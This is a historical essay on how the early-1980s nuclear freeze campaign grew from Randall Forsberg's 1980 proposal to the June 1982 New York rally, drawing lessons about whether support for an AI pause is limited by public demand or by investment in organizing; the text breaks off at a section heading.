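# The Nuclear Freeze Campaign's Rapid Rise and What It Implies About Demand for an AI Pause

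## The nuclear freeze, the AI pause and the question of demand or investment

The nuclear freeze campaign was a mass movement in the United States in the early 1980s that wanted the American and Soviet governments to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It grew out of defense researcher Randall Forsberg's four-page 1980 paper, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" (the Call). A little over two years later, up to a million people rallied for the freeze in New York. "The freeze" means both the halt that Forsberg proposed and the campaign for it.

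An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more capable AI systems. In 2026 supporters and critics of a pause began to treat the nuclear freeze campaign as its model, and Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, urged people who want to stop the AI companies to learn from it. Marches for an AI pause, however, remain small. Perhaps few people want a pause enough to march for it, or perhaps many would march but hardly anyone has asked them. Money spent on organizers is mostly wasted if the first explanation is right, but badly needed if the second is.

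### The arms race around 1980

Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built about 97 percent of all nuclear warheads made since 1945, and that the world's stock peaked above 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of the argument was about "strategic" weapons, which could reach the other superpower's homeland from silos, submarines or heavy bombers. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* includes, with the treaty text, both governments' declarations of how many launchers and bombers they had on June 18, 1979. Norris, Arkin and Cochran collected the Pentagon's published warhead figures in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*.

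| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missile launchers, June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers, June 1979 | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers, June 1979 | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1980 (Pentagon) | 9,200 | 6,000 |

Rough parity meant that the Soviet Union had about a tenth more launchers and bombers, while the United States had about 50% more warheads. (Norris and his co-authors put both warhead counts higher, at about 10,800 American and 6,600 Soviet at the end of 1979.) But in the Pentagon's series, the Soviet warhead count rose from a little over 4,000 at the start of 1978 to 7,000 at the start of 1981, while the American count stayed around 9,000. People could see in the same figures either a balance worth preserving or a rival catching up fast. Ronald Reagan, who became president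 in January 1981, went further and said the Soviets had a "definite margin of superiority."

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, on the day of those declarations. It would have capped each side at 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. By the declared numbers, the lower cap would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 and the United States 33. But the treaty expressly permitted modernization and replacement within the limits, and it let each side test and deploy one new type of light land-based missile.

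Even the SALT II treaty never came into force. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. In a January 3 statement, the White House (1980) called considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time." Arms control specialists interviewed that month for *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) doubted that the Senate would ratify it that year, if at all, and it never did. When the Call came out in April 1980, the main arms control agreement of the day had been stalled in the Senate for three months.

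### What the freeze asked for, and what an AI pause asks for

The Call's central request was that the two countries agree to "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons." The halt would also cover missiles, as well as any new planes whose main purpose was to carry such weapons. Even a hostile account, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, records that local campaigners used the same text for their petitions.

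Testing meant nuclear explosions and missile test flights. Supporters reasoned that neither side could make significant advances in weapon design without tests, so a test ban would end the race in quality as well as quantity. Production meant making plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons, assembling warheads, and building missiles and nuclear bombers. Without a production ban, either side could have stockpiled new weapons and fielded them quickly if the agreement broke down. Deployment meant putting new missiles or aircraft into service. In her November 1982 *Scientific American* article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that the halt had to cover all three because a complete freeze would be easier to verify, by satellite and on-site inspection.

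The freeze would have left existing arsenals in place. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 account of the proposal and the debate over it, lists what the freeze would still have allowed. Each side could repair its missiles and bombers or replace them with others of the same type. New submarines could replace old ones, one for one, if they carried existing missiles. The freeze did not cover non-nuclear air defenses or anti-submarine forces. Critics thought this dangerous because Soviet air defenses could improve while American bombers could not. Supporters suggested several rules for aircraft that could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs, but did not settle on one. The two sides would negotiate reductions later and separately. The National Academies also note that nobody ever produced an "authoritative" detailed version. Most voters encountered the freeze as a short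 resolution and never had to form a view on details such as submarine replacement.

Like the nuclear freeze, an AI pause would leave the present generation alone, since halting the development of more capable systems does not by itself require anyone to switch off those already in use. A temporary pause would run for a set period. A conditional one would last until someone met a requirement, such as showing that a more capable system would be safe. Some campaigners in 2026 say "freeze AI." But the nuclear freeze named two governments, which owned the weapons, whereas private companies in more than one country build the leading AI systems. Anyone proposing a pause therefore has to specify whom it binds and who checks compliance, and there are many ways to do that.

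### Two explanations of a small march

Suppose a poll finds that most people favor an AI pause, but only a few hundred march for one. One explanation is that people favor a pause but do not care enough to act. They would accept one if offered, but they worry much more about rent, health care or immigration. The other is that plenty of people would act, but few have been invited by anyone they know or trust, because so little money and staff time has gone into inviting them.

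The first explanation is about *demand*, meaning how many people want a measure and how strongly, including whether they would act for it. A poll captures only part of this. In April 1982, an AP/NBC poll found 74 percent for a verifiable two-sided freeze and 18 percent against, which shows how widely people wanted a freeze but not how much they would do to get one. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023) use the word similarly in *Dynamics of Demand*, to mean a society's potential for protest on an issue. Their companion chapter, *Dynamics of Supply* (2023), covers the opportunities to protest that organizers stage.

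*Salience* is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. In 1982 Forsberg ranked the freeze as the major public issue after the economy, though her claim about its salience deserves some caution because she founded the campaign. People mostly manage not to think about nuclear war, but that doesn't make it less likely. Meyer's *How to Save the World*, a review of eight decades of protest against nuclear weapons, stresses that the attention an issue gets has no necessary relationship to its urgency.

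The second explanation is *organizing investment*, the money, paid staff and volunteer time that go into recruiting people and giving them something to do. For example, a private funder in Massachusetts put up the freeze campaign's first money in 1980. Investment achieves more when organizers can enlist *existing organizations*, groups that already had members, staff and local branches before the campaign began. One such group in the freeze was the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker body that co-published the Call.

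*Mobilization* is the process of reaching sympathizers, persuading them to act and getting them to turn up. The historian Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that freeze volunteers collected more than 2.3 million signatures by taking petitions around their own towns. Mobilization can fail at any step. In research on the Dutch peace movement, Klandermans and Oegema distinguished four reasons why a person might miss a mass demonstration: they didn't sympathize with the movement, nobody tried to recruit them, they weren't motivated to go, or something prevented them on the day. A poll majority rules out the first reason for most people but is almost no evidence about the other three.

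In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 70 percent favor a pause and 350 people march. Organizers may have reached half of the 700,000 sympathizers and drawn one in a thousand of those to the march, or they may have reached only 7,000 and drawn one in twenty. The poll and the march would be the same in both cases. But if organizers then reached every sympathizer and turnout rates held, the march would grow to 700 people in the first case and 35,000 in the second.

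The useful measure is therefore the share of people who act when asked, which polls and head counts don't provide. Organizers presumably start with the keenest people, so an early success rate of one in twenty would fall as they approached others. Asking can also make people care more, in which case some of the measured demand comes from the investment in organizing.

### Two theories of why movements grow

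Sociologists have debated a general version of this question for half a century. *Resource mobilization theory* holds that movements grow when organizations and money become available, since grievances are always present. On this view, the freeze grew after 1980 because groups and funders took up the Call, not because of fear of the bomb, which was already 35 years old.

The classic statement is *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977). It defines a social movement as only a set of opinions in favor of some change, and treats the organizations that act on those opinions as separate. The organizations can therefore grow or shrink without a matching change in how many people hold the opinions, or how strongly. It also starts from the economist Mancur Olson's observation that few people will contribute to a movement on their own, because everyone enjoys what it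 wins whether or not they helped. One of its examples is the campaign for Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Older people no doubt needed the money, but they formed groups to lobby for Medicare only after the bill had reached Congress, and a lobbying group that the labor federation AFL-CIO had set up did the organizing.

Anyone who cites this theory to show that AI pause activism lacks only money has assumed the point in dispute. The theory starts from the premise that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement. That line comes from two other sociologists, Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, who thought the assumption extreme. McCarthy and Zald wrote that they were "willing to assume" it, and they called their theory partial. They had some evidence for playing down grievances, mainly studies that found little link between deprivation and protest.

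*Political opportunity* means the conditions outside a movement, such as government policy or divided elites, that make protest more or less likely to spread (Meyer and Minkoff 2004). In the case of the freeze, the collapse of SALT II gave experts who favored arms control a reason to look for allies among the public. Meyer thinks nuclear weapons specialists usually take their argument outside government when they are losing it inside. In his judgment, shifts in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of movements against nuclear weapons than organizers' clever tactics do.

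If he is right, demand and investment are harder to separate as explanations than they seem. An alarming change of policy can make ordinary people care more, and it can also prompt donors and established groups to look for a campaign to back. A burst of protest after such a change fits either explanation until someone establishes which of these happened, and in what order.

### Why a fast-growing movement is useful evidence

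The freeze campaign's rapid growth helps narrow down its causes. Conditions that had existed for decades cannot explain on their own why a mass campaign appeared between 1980 and 1982. Nuclear weapons had been frightening since 1945, and the idea of a freeze was also old. The United States proposed a partial one to the Soviet Union in 1964, and the Senate passed a resolution for a broader one in 1970. Yet substantial grassroots support developed only from 1980, so whatever made the difference probably changed within a few years. Forsberg published the Call months before Reagan took office, so Reagan's policies cannot explain its existence, though they may explain much of its spread.

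Using the freeze this way has two problems. First, several things changed at once, and a single case is not enough to fully separate their effects. Second, people remember the freeze because it drew a crowd. Meyer describes a march to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023, on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary and just after the release of a big-budget film about Robert Oppenheimer. The organizers' own photographs suggest that a couple of dozen people took part. Most protests against nuclear weapons have been closer in size to that march than to the 1982 protest in New York.

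Four parts of the freeze's rise need separate examination: the proposal itself, the organizations that carried it, the money behind it, and the Cold War fear around it. The proposal's wording and the fear mainly affected how many people wanted a freeze and how badly, while the organizations and the money mainly affected how many of those people were asked to act.

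## From the 1980 proposal to the 1982 rally in New York

### Forsberg's speech and the writing of the Call

Randall Forsberg entered arms control as a typist at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. There she learned that test ban talks had broken down because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three, and she wondered why they hadn't settled on five. The historian Bradford Martin tells the story in *Calling to Halt*, his chapter on the freeze. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate in military policy and arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, according to Wittner, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975.

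Forsberg thought these groups needed a shared goal they could reach. In mid-1979 she suggested two, a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad. She had dropped the second by December, when she addressed the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a major anti-nuclear organization. Mobilization and its main backers already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Twenty years later, Forsberg recalled telling them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you."

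Peace group leaders asked her for a formal proposal, and she began drafting it in late December. She circulated the text among leading activists and collected comments and individual endorsements. In April 1980, about four months after the speech, her new Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies published the Call jointly with the Fellowship of Reconciliation, the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC) and a religious antiwar group, Clergy and Laity Concerned.

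The Call supported its central request with a few simple facts. The two countries had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, enough to destroy every city in the northern hemisphere in half an hour, and they planned to build about 20,000 more warheads. It also described what the money saved by a freeze could pay for at home. Forsberg explained her aim in Time's March 1982 article *Thinking About The Unthinkable*: "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

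She did not expect quick results. She and the peace activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the wider public through a long education drive. It would take the freeze into electoral politics only after that.

At first, even peace organizations needed some persuading. AFSC's history describes a "deep and soul-searching discussion" among its New England peace staff, who worried that the freeze would not abolish nuclear weapons or remove the danger of war. They eventually backed it as a first step. Time reported that the booklet attracted little attention outside peace organizations.

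In August 1980, four months after publication, the campaign had a text, a handful of sponsoring groups, a list of endorsers and one local ballot drive, but no national organization. That September, Forsberg led a meeting in a church building across the street from the United Nations. Randy Kehler, who later became the campaign's national coordinator, considered it the campaign's first organizing meeting. Most attendees came from the Northeast.

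### The western Massachusetts vote of November 1980

Kehler ran the local ballot drive. In the fall of 1979 he was working at the Traprock Peace Center in western Massachusetts and looking for a way to talk to his neighbors about the arms race, which most people found too abstract and complicated to discuss. He found one in an amendment that Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, had introduced during the Senate's debate on SALT II. It called for the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In an interview for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, Kehler remembered thinking, "This is something I could talk to my neighbor about."

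Massachusetts lets citizens who collect enough signatures put an advisory question on the ballot. Kehler had already organized referendums against nuclear power plants, and Frances Crowe of the AFSC's western Massachusetts office joined him. Volunteers gathered signatures at supermarkets and shopping centers. They spent the summer and fall holding house meetings, showing films and giving talks in schools. Kehler said the ballot question helped because people opened up when a canvasser told them they would be voting on it in November.

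Accounts differ on how this drive related to the Call. Wittner writes that enthusiasts "jumped the gun," to the dismay of the movement's leaders, and that Kehler, Crowe and others then threw themselves into the campaign to avoid losing its first test. Kehler says that he and his colleagues began in January 1980, three months before the Call came out, and joined Forsberg afterwards. The ballot wording fits Kehler's version, since it did not include the word "freeze." It asked whether the district's state senator should support a resolution asking the president to propose "a mutual nuclear weapons moratorium immediately halting the testing, production, and deployment" of warheads and delivery systems. The question also asked Congress to move the money to civilian use.

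The question went to voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts on November 4, 1980, the day Reagan won the presidency. *Massachusetts Election Statistics 1980* contains the official returns.

| State senate district | Yes | No | Left blank | Yes, among those who answered | Cities and towns in favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franklin and Hampshire | 41,190 | 22,665 | 7,885 | 64.5% | 26 of 27 |
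| Berkshire | 33,319 | 22,783 | 12,874 | 59.4% | 30 of 32 |
| Hampden | 20,570 | 20,195 | 13,408 | 50.5% | 1 of 3 |
| All three | 95,079 | 65,643 | 34,167 | 59.2% | 57 of 62 |

The often-quoted 59 percent is right, but the returns show that 57 of the 62 cities and towns voted yes, not 59 as is just as often claimed. Rowe, Becket and Otis voted no, and Massachusetts Election Statistics shows that Springfield and Wilbraham did too, by 178 and 36 votes. Perhaps an early tally had those two voting yes.

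Reagan's supporters clearly did not all reject the proposal. Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980 President General Election* shows Reagan leading in 24 of the 32 Berkshire municipalities, and 22 of those 24 approved the moratorium. In Franklin County, he led in 11 of the 18 towns that voted on the question, and 10 of those 11 approved it. Colrain, where Kehler gave his interview, backed Reagan over Carter by 364 to 207 and the moratorium by nearly the same ratio, 436 to 247.

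Some accounts overstate this. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, a review of a history of the freeze, writes that the districts "went for Reagan," but Carter carried Berkshire County by about 2,400 votes. Reagan won most of its small towns, while Carter won Pittsfield and North Adams.

The weapons moratorium had supporters well beyond the people who already agreed with local anti-nuclear activists. Massachusetts Election Statistics records that voters in the Franklin and Hampshire district narrowly rejected a moratorium on building and licensing nuclear power plants, by 32,373 to 31,934. On the same day, nearly 65 percent of the same electorate voted for the weapons moratorium. This suggests that its success did not only reflect western Massachusetts's liberal politics.

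The number of voters who left the weapons question blank is less encouraging for the campaign. In Berkshire, 19 percent skipped it, while only about 1 percent skipped the presidential race. People often skip ballot questions, and in the Franklin and Hampshire district about as many skipped the one on nuclear power. Still, across the three districts, just under half of everyone who turned out voted yes. The vote is good evidence that many people favored a two-sided halt before Reagan took office and before a national campaign existed, but much weaker evidence of how many of them cared.

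After the election, Kehler stayed on the phone until three in the morning, trying to interest every major news outlet in the country, but they told him it was no story. *The Nation* and a few peace and religious journals carried it, and activists elsewhere learned of it there. In Southern California, Nick Seidita recalled jumping from his chair when he read the news. He reasoned that if people could put the freeze on the ballot in Massachusetts, they could do it in California. He and his wife Jo started the drive that became Proposition 12.

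### From Georgetown to the Vermont town meetings

In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University in Washington for the campaign's first national conference. They disagreed about what the freeze was for. Some considered it a worthwhile arms control goal in itself, while others, including Forsberg, hoped that winning it would open a wider argument about militarism. A campaign against militarism in general would have had to oppose US intervention in the Third World, and would probably have lost many of the freeze's mainstream supporters.

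The conference kept to the single demand and adopted a four-phase strategy: showing that the idea could win, building public support, pressing policymakers, and making the freeze national policy. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class." The organizers turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. Kehler became coordinator and the first person on the national payroll.

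That same month, 16 towns in Vermont and New Hampshire passed freeze measures at their annual town meetings. By April 1981, a year after the Call, the campaign had a strategy, a coordinator and favorable votes in 73 cities and towns, all in three New England states. The national press had hardly mentioned it, and the St. Louis clearinghouse did not open until December.

Growth over the next few months is hard to measure, because the central office lost track of it. Kehler remembered that by the end of 1981 new local groups were appearing faster than his staff could list them, sometimes a hundred or more between the time a list went to the printer and the time it went out. He had every reason to describe his campaign as a spontaneous uprising. But an outside count from March 1982 shows that something large had happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*,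 a 1982 collection of press articles, includes a *U.S. News & World Report* survey that found 20,000 volunteers working from 149 offices in 47 states. (The number of volunteers was the campaign's own estimate.)

Early in 1982, Forsberg and Kehler visited the State Department, where an official told them that the huge European protests of the previous fall would pass because popular movements were "all flashes in the pan." By Kehler's account, the official did not know who they were or what the freeze was.

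That changed on March 2, 1982, when most Vermont towns voted on the freeze at town meeting, the yearly gathering where residents decide local business. In Cornwall, the freeze item came between a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a town hall parking lot. Opponents mostly objected that a town meeting was the wrong place for the issue. One retired army colonel admitted that the idea was appealing but thought it "pretty silly" for townspeople to advise the country on foreign policy.

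The Burlington Free Press (1982) had counted 129 towns in favor by the next morning. Colchester voted yes by 1,195 to 638 and Pittsfield by 43 to 2, but Franklin voted no by 113 to 11 and Danville by 152 to 73. Wittner gives the usual final figure of 159 of 180 town meetings. According to The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power*, the article was on the agenda in 192 towns and passed in all but 32. Both counts give about 160 approvals, but the total number of towns differs, possibly because some towns never voted on the substance. Goshen tabled the article, and Barton residents decided by 56 to 32 not to vote on it.

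New Hampshire held its town meetings in mid-March, and 33 of the 44 participating communities voted for a freeze. Together the two states went from 16 approvals in March 1981 to about 190 in March 1982, roughly a twelvefold increase. Because town meetings come once a year, this is the cleanest year-on-year comparison in the campaign's record.

More towns approved the freeze largely because more towns voted on it, after the campaign's local volunteers got the article onto their agendas. Reagan's first year in office very likely produced some of those volunteers, and his war talk may also have won over some voters. But Massachusetts had already shown in 1980, before he took office, that a majority would support the freeze if asked. Voting yes at a meeting takes little effort, though, and most of the Vermonters who did so had come for other town business.

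### Congress and the state legislatures

The Vermont votes were the campaign's first big national news story, and reporters described the movement as having come from nowhere. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, had introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts now wanted to lead one in the Senate with Hatfield. Kennedy spoke by phone with Forsberg and Kehler the night after the campaign's second annual conference, in Denver.

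The organizers were thrilled but uneasy. Their strategy was to stay out of Washington until the campaign had a solid base across the country, because the veterans among them expected to lose badly there without one. "I mean who was going to say no to Senators Kennedy and Hatfield," Kehler said later. Forsberg and Sommaripa's four-year plan was now about two years ahead of schedule.

Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution on March 10, 1982, with the support of 139 members of Congress. The nonbinding resolution called for the president to negotiate an immediate freeze with the Soviet Union, followed by major reductions. Within about two weeks, 22 senators and 150 representatives supported it.

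A rival resolution from John Warner, a Republican, and Henry Jackson, a Democrat, did better in the Senate. It proposed a freeze that would begin only after the United States had caught up with the Soviet Union or both sides had agreed to deep cuts. Fifty-six other senators joined them. The word "freeze" had become so popular that senators who opposed an immediate halt used it for their own proposals. In a televised news conference on March 31, Reagan endorsed the Warner-Jackson resolution and argued that an immediate freeze would remove any Soviet incentive to negotiate cuts.

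Twenty-four months after the proposal, the president was answering the campaign on national television. *Time* had just counted freeze resolutions from 257 New England town meetings, 31 city councils and six state legislatures. The Seiditas needed a little over 300,000 signatures in California, and organizers had collected more than 600,000. *U.S. News* estimated that over a million Americans had signed a freeze petition or voted for a freeze.

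By mid-June, *U.S. News* reported, the campaign had nearly 2 million petition signatures, volunteers in 48 states, resolutions from 125 city councils, and votes in favor from one or both houses of 12 state legislatures. In about three months, the number of city council resolutions had quadrupled and the number of state legislatures with favorable votes had doubled. About 200 members of Congress had endorsed a freeze. According to Wittner, the campaign was established in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts by the middle of the year, though it was weaker in the South.

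On June 9, three days before the rally in New York, the Republican-controlled Senate Foreign Relations Committee still rejected a freeze resolution. The vote was 10 to 6, almost entirely along party lines.

### June 12, 1982

Peace groups timed the rally for the United Nations' second special session on disarmament, which opened in New York on June 7. A wide coalition, separate from the freeze campaign's own office, organized it. In March, its members said they hoped more than 200,000 people would attend. The week before the rally, 85,000 people filled the Rose Bowl in Pasadena, California, for a benefit concert tied to the same session.

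The day began with speeches at Dag Hammarskjold Plaza, near the UN. People then marched across town to the Great Lawn in Central Park for an afternoon of speeches and music (WNYC, 2015). The march was about four miles long. Gina Leon writes that the crowd filled Second, Third, Fifth, Sixth, Seventh and Madison avenues, and that buses had been arriving from around the country all morning.

The speakers included Forsberg and Helen Caldicott, the pediatrician who led Physicians for Social Responsibility. Coretta Scott King, the widow of Martin Luther King Jr., told the marchers there were too many of them for the president and Congress to miss the message. Bruce Springsteen, Joan Baez, James Taylor and Linda Ronstadt performed.

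The crowd included Second World War veterans, trade unionists, Quakers, Catholic bishops, college students, small children and people in their eighties. Some came from Japan, Europe, the Soviet Union, Zambia and Bangladesh. "It's not just the hippies and crazies anymore," one demonstrator told the *New York Times*. Kehler remembered banners from freeze groups in Southern Indiana and Florida. He cautioned that the rally was not simply a freeze event, although the freeze was the leading issue and its slogans were everywhere.

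The rally had no tickets, and estimates of the crowd vary by a factor of two. The estimate with the clearest origin is from the police, who, according to Leon, put the crowd in Central Park at more than 750,000 by mid-afternoon. Some reporters gave lower figures. *Throngs fill Manhattan to protest nuclear weapons* (Montgomery, 1982), the next day's *New York Times* story, reportedly gave a range of 500,000 to 700,000. *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982), by two student journalists, gave a figure of "more than half a million people."

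Within the week, The Michigan Daily (1982) reported a crowd of 500,000 to a million. The higher figure later became the one people remember. Jonathan Schell's *Remembering June 12* (The Nation, 2007) gives approximately a million, Wittner nearly a million, and Cortright an estimated one million, though the photo caption in Cortright's article gives about 750,000. These writers generally don't say who counted. People also came and went all day, so the total who took part could well have exceeded the number in the park at any one time.

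About 750,000 seems the safest estimate of the rally's attendance, though a million is possible. The choice matters little for most purposes, because even the lowest estimate is two and a half times what the organizers had hoped for in March, and both Wittner and WNYC call the rally the largest political gathering in American history up to that time.

The organizers' forecast helps show how fast the campaign was growing. They were experienced, knew their mailing lists, and had already seen the Vermont votes. Unless they deliberately set a low target, they underestimated demand for the march, three months ahead, by a factor of at least two and a half. Presumably many of the people who came were not on any group's mailing list in March.

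### When the clock should start

The rally took place 26 months after the Call's publication. This is the usual measure of the freeze's rise, and it makes the campaign look very fast. *U.S. News* made it look even faster by counting from the Georgetown conference, 15 months before the rally. According to *Time*, the proposal began to draw wide support after the Massachusetts vote, 19 months before the rally.

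There is also a good case for starting earlier. Hatfield introduced his amendment in 1979, before Forsberg had begun drafting. But Kehler understood that Hatfield had taken the idea largely from advisers, including members of Sojourners, a Christian community in Washington. They had spent a couple of years discussing it with Forsberg, Pam Solo and others in the peace movement. If Kehler is right, the amendment and the Call both came out of the same conversations, which began around 1977.

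The movement's people and organizing habits also predated the 1980 proposal. Schell traces the movement to the resistance to nuclear power in the 1970s, and Kehler's career supports this, since he learned to run ballot campaigns by opposing reactors. In May 1978 activists held a rally for the UN's first special session on disarmament. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*, the rally's success showed them that people were still willing to demonstrate on the issue. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania brought environmentalists and peace activists closer together. That year the AFSC also sent a delegation that included Forsberg to the Soviet Union to find out whether a mutual halt was feasible.

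Some of the sponsors were much older. In 1982, the Fellowship of Reconciliation was 66 years old and the disarmament group SANE was about 25. Kehler was irritated when reporters called the freeze a sudden phenomenon, because they "didn't know anything about the years of organizing that led up to that."

He was right about the organizing, but the reporters had a point as well. The older groups had wanted to halt the arms race for years without drawing anything like this response. The public adopted this particular demand quickly, and April 1980 is a fair starting date for that. The effort behind it began earlier and included at least three years of discussion among people who already knew each other and several years of practice in the campaign against nuclear power. Any comparison of another movement's speed with the freeze's should measure both from the same kind of event. Counting one from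 its first public demand and the other from its activists' first meetings would make the second look several years slower than it was.

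## Why a two-sided halt was easy to support

### How Forsberg chose the demand

Forsberg explained her December 1979 speech in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*. She had ten minutes and an audience of about 600 activists, whose groups wanted everything from the cancellation of a single weapon to total disarmament. She thought this mixture confused the public. In her view, campaigns against one weapon were too small to motivate people, utopian demands also failed to, and one-sided demands put them off. She therefore asked the groups to unite behind a single demand that went further than cancelling one weapons system, stopped short of disarmament, and bound the Soviet Union as well as the United States.

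She also believed that people became hopeless when they heard only about the size of the arsenals and the effects of nuclear war, and that a concrete first step would give them something to work for.

She had learned from SALT II that a modest proposal was not necessarily easier to pass. In her view, the treaty merely set ceilings on the next generation of weapons and eliminated none of them, yet the right still fiercely opposed it. If even a treaty that weak needed a public movement behind it, the movement might as well ask for more.

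Forsberg gave this account in 1987, after the campaign had caught on, so she may have made her plan sound tidier than it was. But the wording of the Call fits her account well. The text, which the Heritage Foundation reproduced, begins "To improve national and international security," an aim that supporters of the military buildup shared. It ends by describing the freeze as "an essential, verifiable first step" toward a lower risk of war and smaller arsenals. The words "mutual" and "verifiable" could reassure people who distrusted the Soviet Union, and "first step" could reassure pacifists. The Call also asked local activists to seek endorsements from town councils, school boards, garden groups and Kiwanis Clubs, so its demand had to be simple enough for such groups to understand and vote on in an evening.

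State campaigns kept the core demand and varied the rest. California's 1982 ballot measure specified a halt "that can be checked and verified by both sides." Michigan's called for Congress to move the savings to civilian use, and New Jersey's called for them to go to "human needs and tax reduction." The New Jersey organizers presumably hoped to attract some voters who would not normally support a peace petition.

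### How far one-sided proposals spread

The Chicago group NOMOR, the Committee for a Nuclear Overkill Moratorium, had already tried a one-sided demand. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Committee for a Nuclear Overkill Moratorium Records*, its founders began meeting in March 1976 under AFSC auspices. They wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons "as a unilateral American initiative," hoping this would start to reverse the arms race.

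NOMOR was a serious organization, with an executive director from 1977, conferences held jointly with SANE and with Clergy and Laity Concerned, letter-writing campaigns, and a benefit concert featuring members of the Chicago Symphony Orchestra. Its strongest support probably came from local academics. It tried to expand nationally, but its following never spread beyond the Chicago region. In 1981 it joined five other local peace organizations to form the Illinois Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign.

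NOMOR had problems besides its one-sided demand, so the demand may not be what held it back, even though the same people became part of a national movement once they adopted a two-sided one. NOMOR was always short of money, and the Swarthmore archivists suggest that it may have failed to grow because its aims overlapped with those of better-known groups such as SANE. Forsberg also thought that Americans had been unwilling to hear criticism of the military for most of the years between 1974 and 1979, and that unwillingness would have hurt a two-sided campaign too.

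Western Europe provides stronger evidence that a movement could grow without a two-sided demand. In early 1980 the British historian E. P. Thompson proposed in his pamphlet *Protest and Survive* that each national movement make unilateral demands on its own government, without "any notion of diplomatic bargaining" (reprinted in the Cold War International History Project's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987*, 2009). In Britain the immediate target was a single weapon, the American cruise missile. Forsberg had rejected both unilateral demands and campaigns against single weapons, yet the European protests of 1981 were huge.

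Perhaps the difference was that Europeans would have the new missiles near their homes. Thompson told readers which airbases were the likely sites and how to drive to them from Oxford and Cambridge. Forsberg recalled that around 1970, people in several American cities had opposed anti-missile defenses because the government planned to put them nearby, although that movement stayed small. Most Americans in 1980 had no such local grievance, so a national campaign needed a broader appeal.

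The Senate's 1970 freeze resolution shows that a two-sided demand was not enough on its own either. The resolution had no grassroots campaign behind it and did not get far. Neither did NOMOR, which had an organization but made a one-sided demand. The freeze campaign of the 1980s had both a grassroots organization and a two-sided demand.

### What the polls measured

Polls in 1982 and 1983 suggest that Forsberg had judged the public correctly. The 74 percent support in the AP/NBC poll of April 1982 was typical. Wittner, using figures compiled by the political analyst William Schneider, reports that support averaged 72 percent and opposition 20 percent in five polls in 1983. Six polls in 1982 gave almost the same result. Forsberg remembered support of 70 to 80 percent, with majorities in every region, at every income level and in both parties.

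People may not have been thinking very hard about the freeze in particular. In 1982 the Congressional Research Service cited a Gallup poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear arsenals by half. That was a far more drastic proposal than a freeze, and at least as popular. Many respondents were probably expressing a general wish for fewer nuclear weapons, provided the Soviet Union reduced its arsenal too.

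The AP/NBC question specified a verifiable freeze on both sides, so even people who expected the Soviets to cheat if they could had little reason to say no. The day after the November 1982 referendums, the Heritage Foundation reported that two decades of surveys had shown Americans consistently opposed to any deal that would leave the United States inferior or rely on the Soviets to police themselves.

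Heritage opposed the freeze but viewed public opinion much as Forsberg did. Both believed that Americans would accept a halt only if the Soviet Union also halted and its compliance could be verified. They disagreed about whether the proposed freeze met those conditions. A poll result of 72 percent therefore showed how many people wanted a fair and verifiable freeze, but not how many would have kept supporting it if they had come to doubt that it was fair or verifiable.

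The Reagan administration spent much of 1982 trying to create those doubts. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials from several departments traveled the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed in July that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail." Yet average support was about the same in 1983 as in 1982. Either most people did not believe the administration, or its arguments did not affect how they answered a question that assumed verification.

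### Would a freeze have locked in a Soviet advantage?

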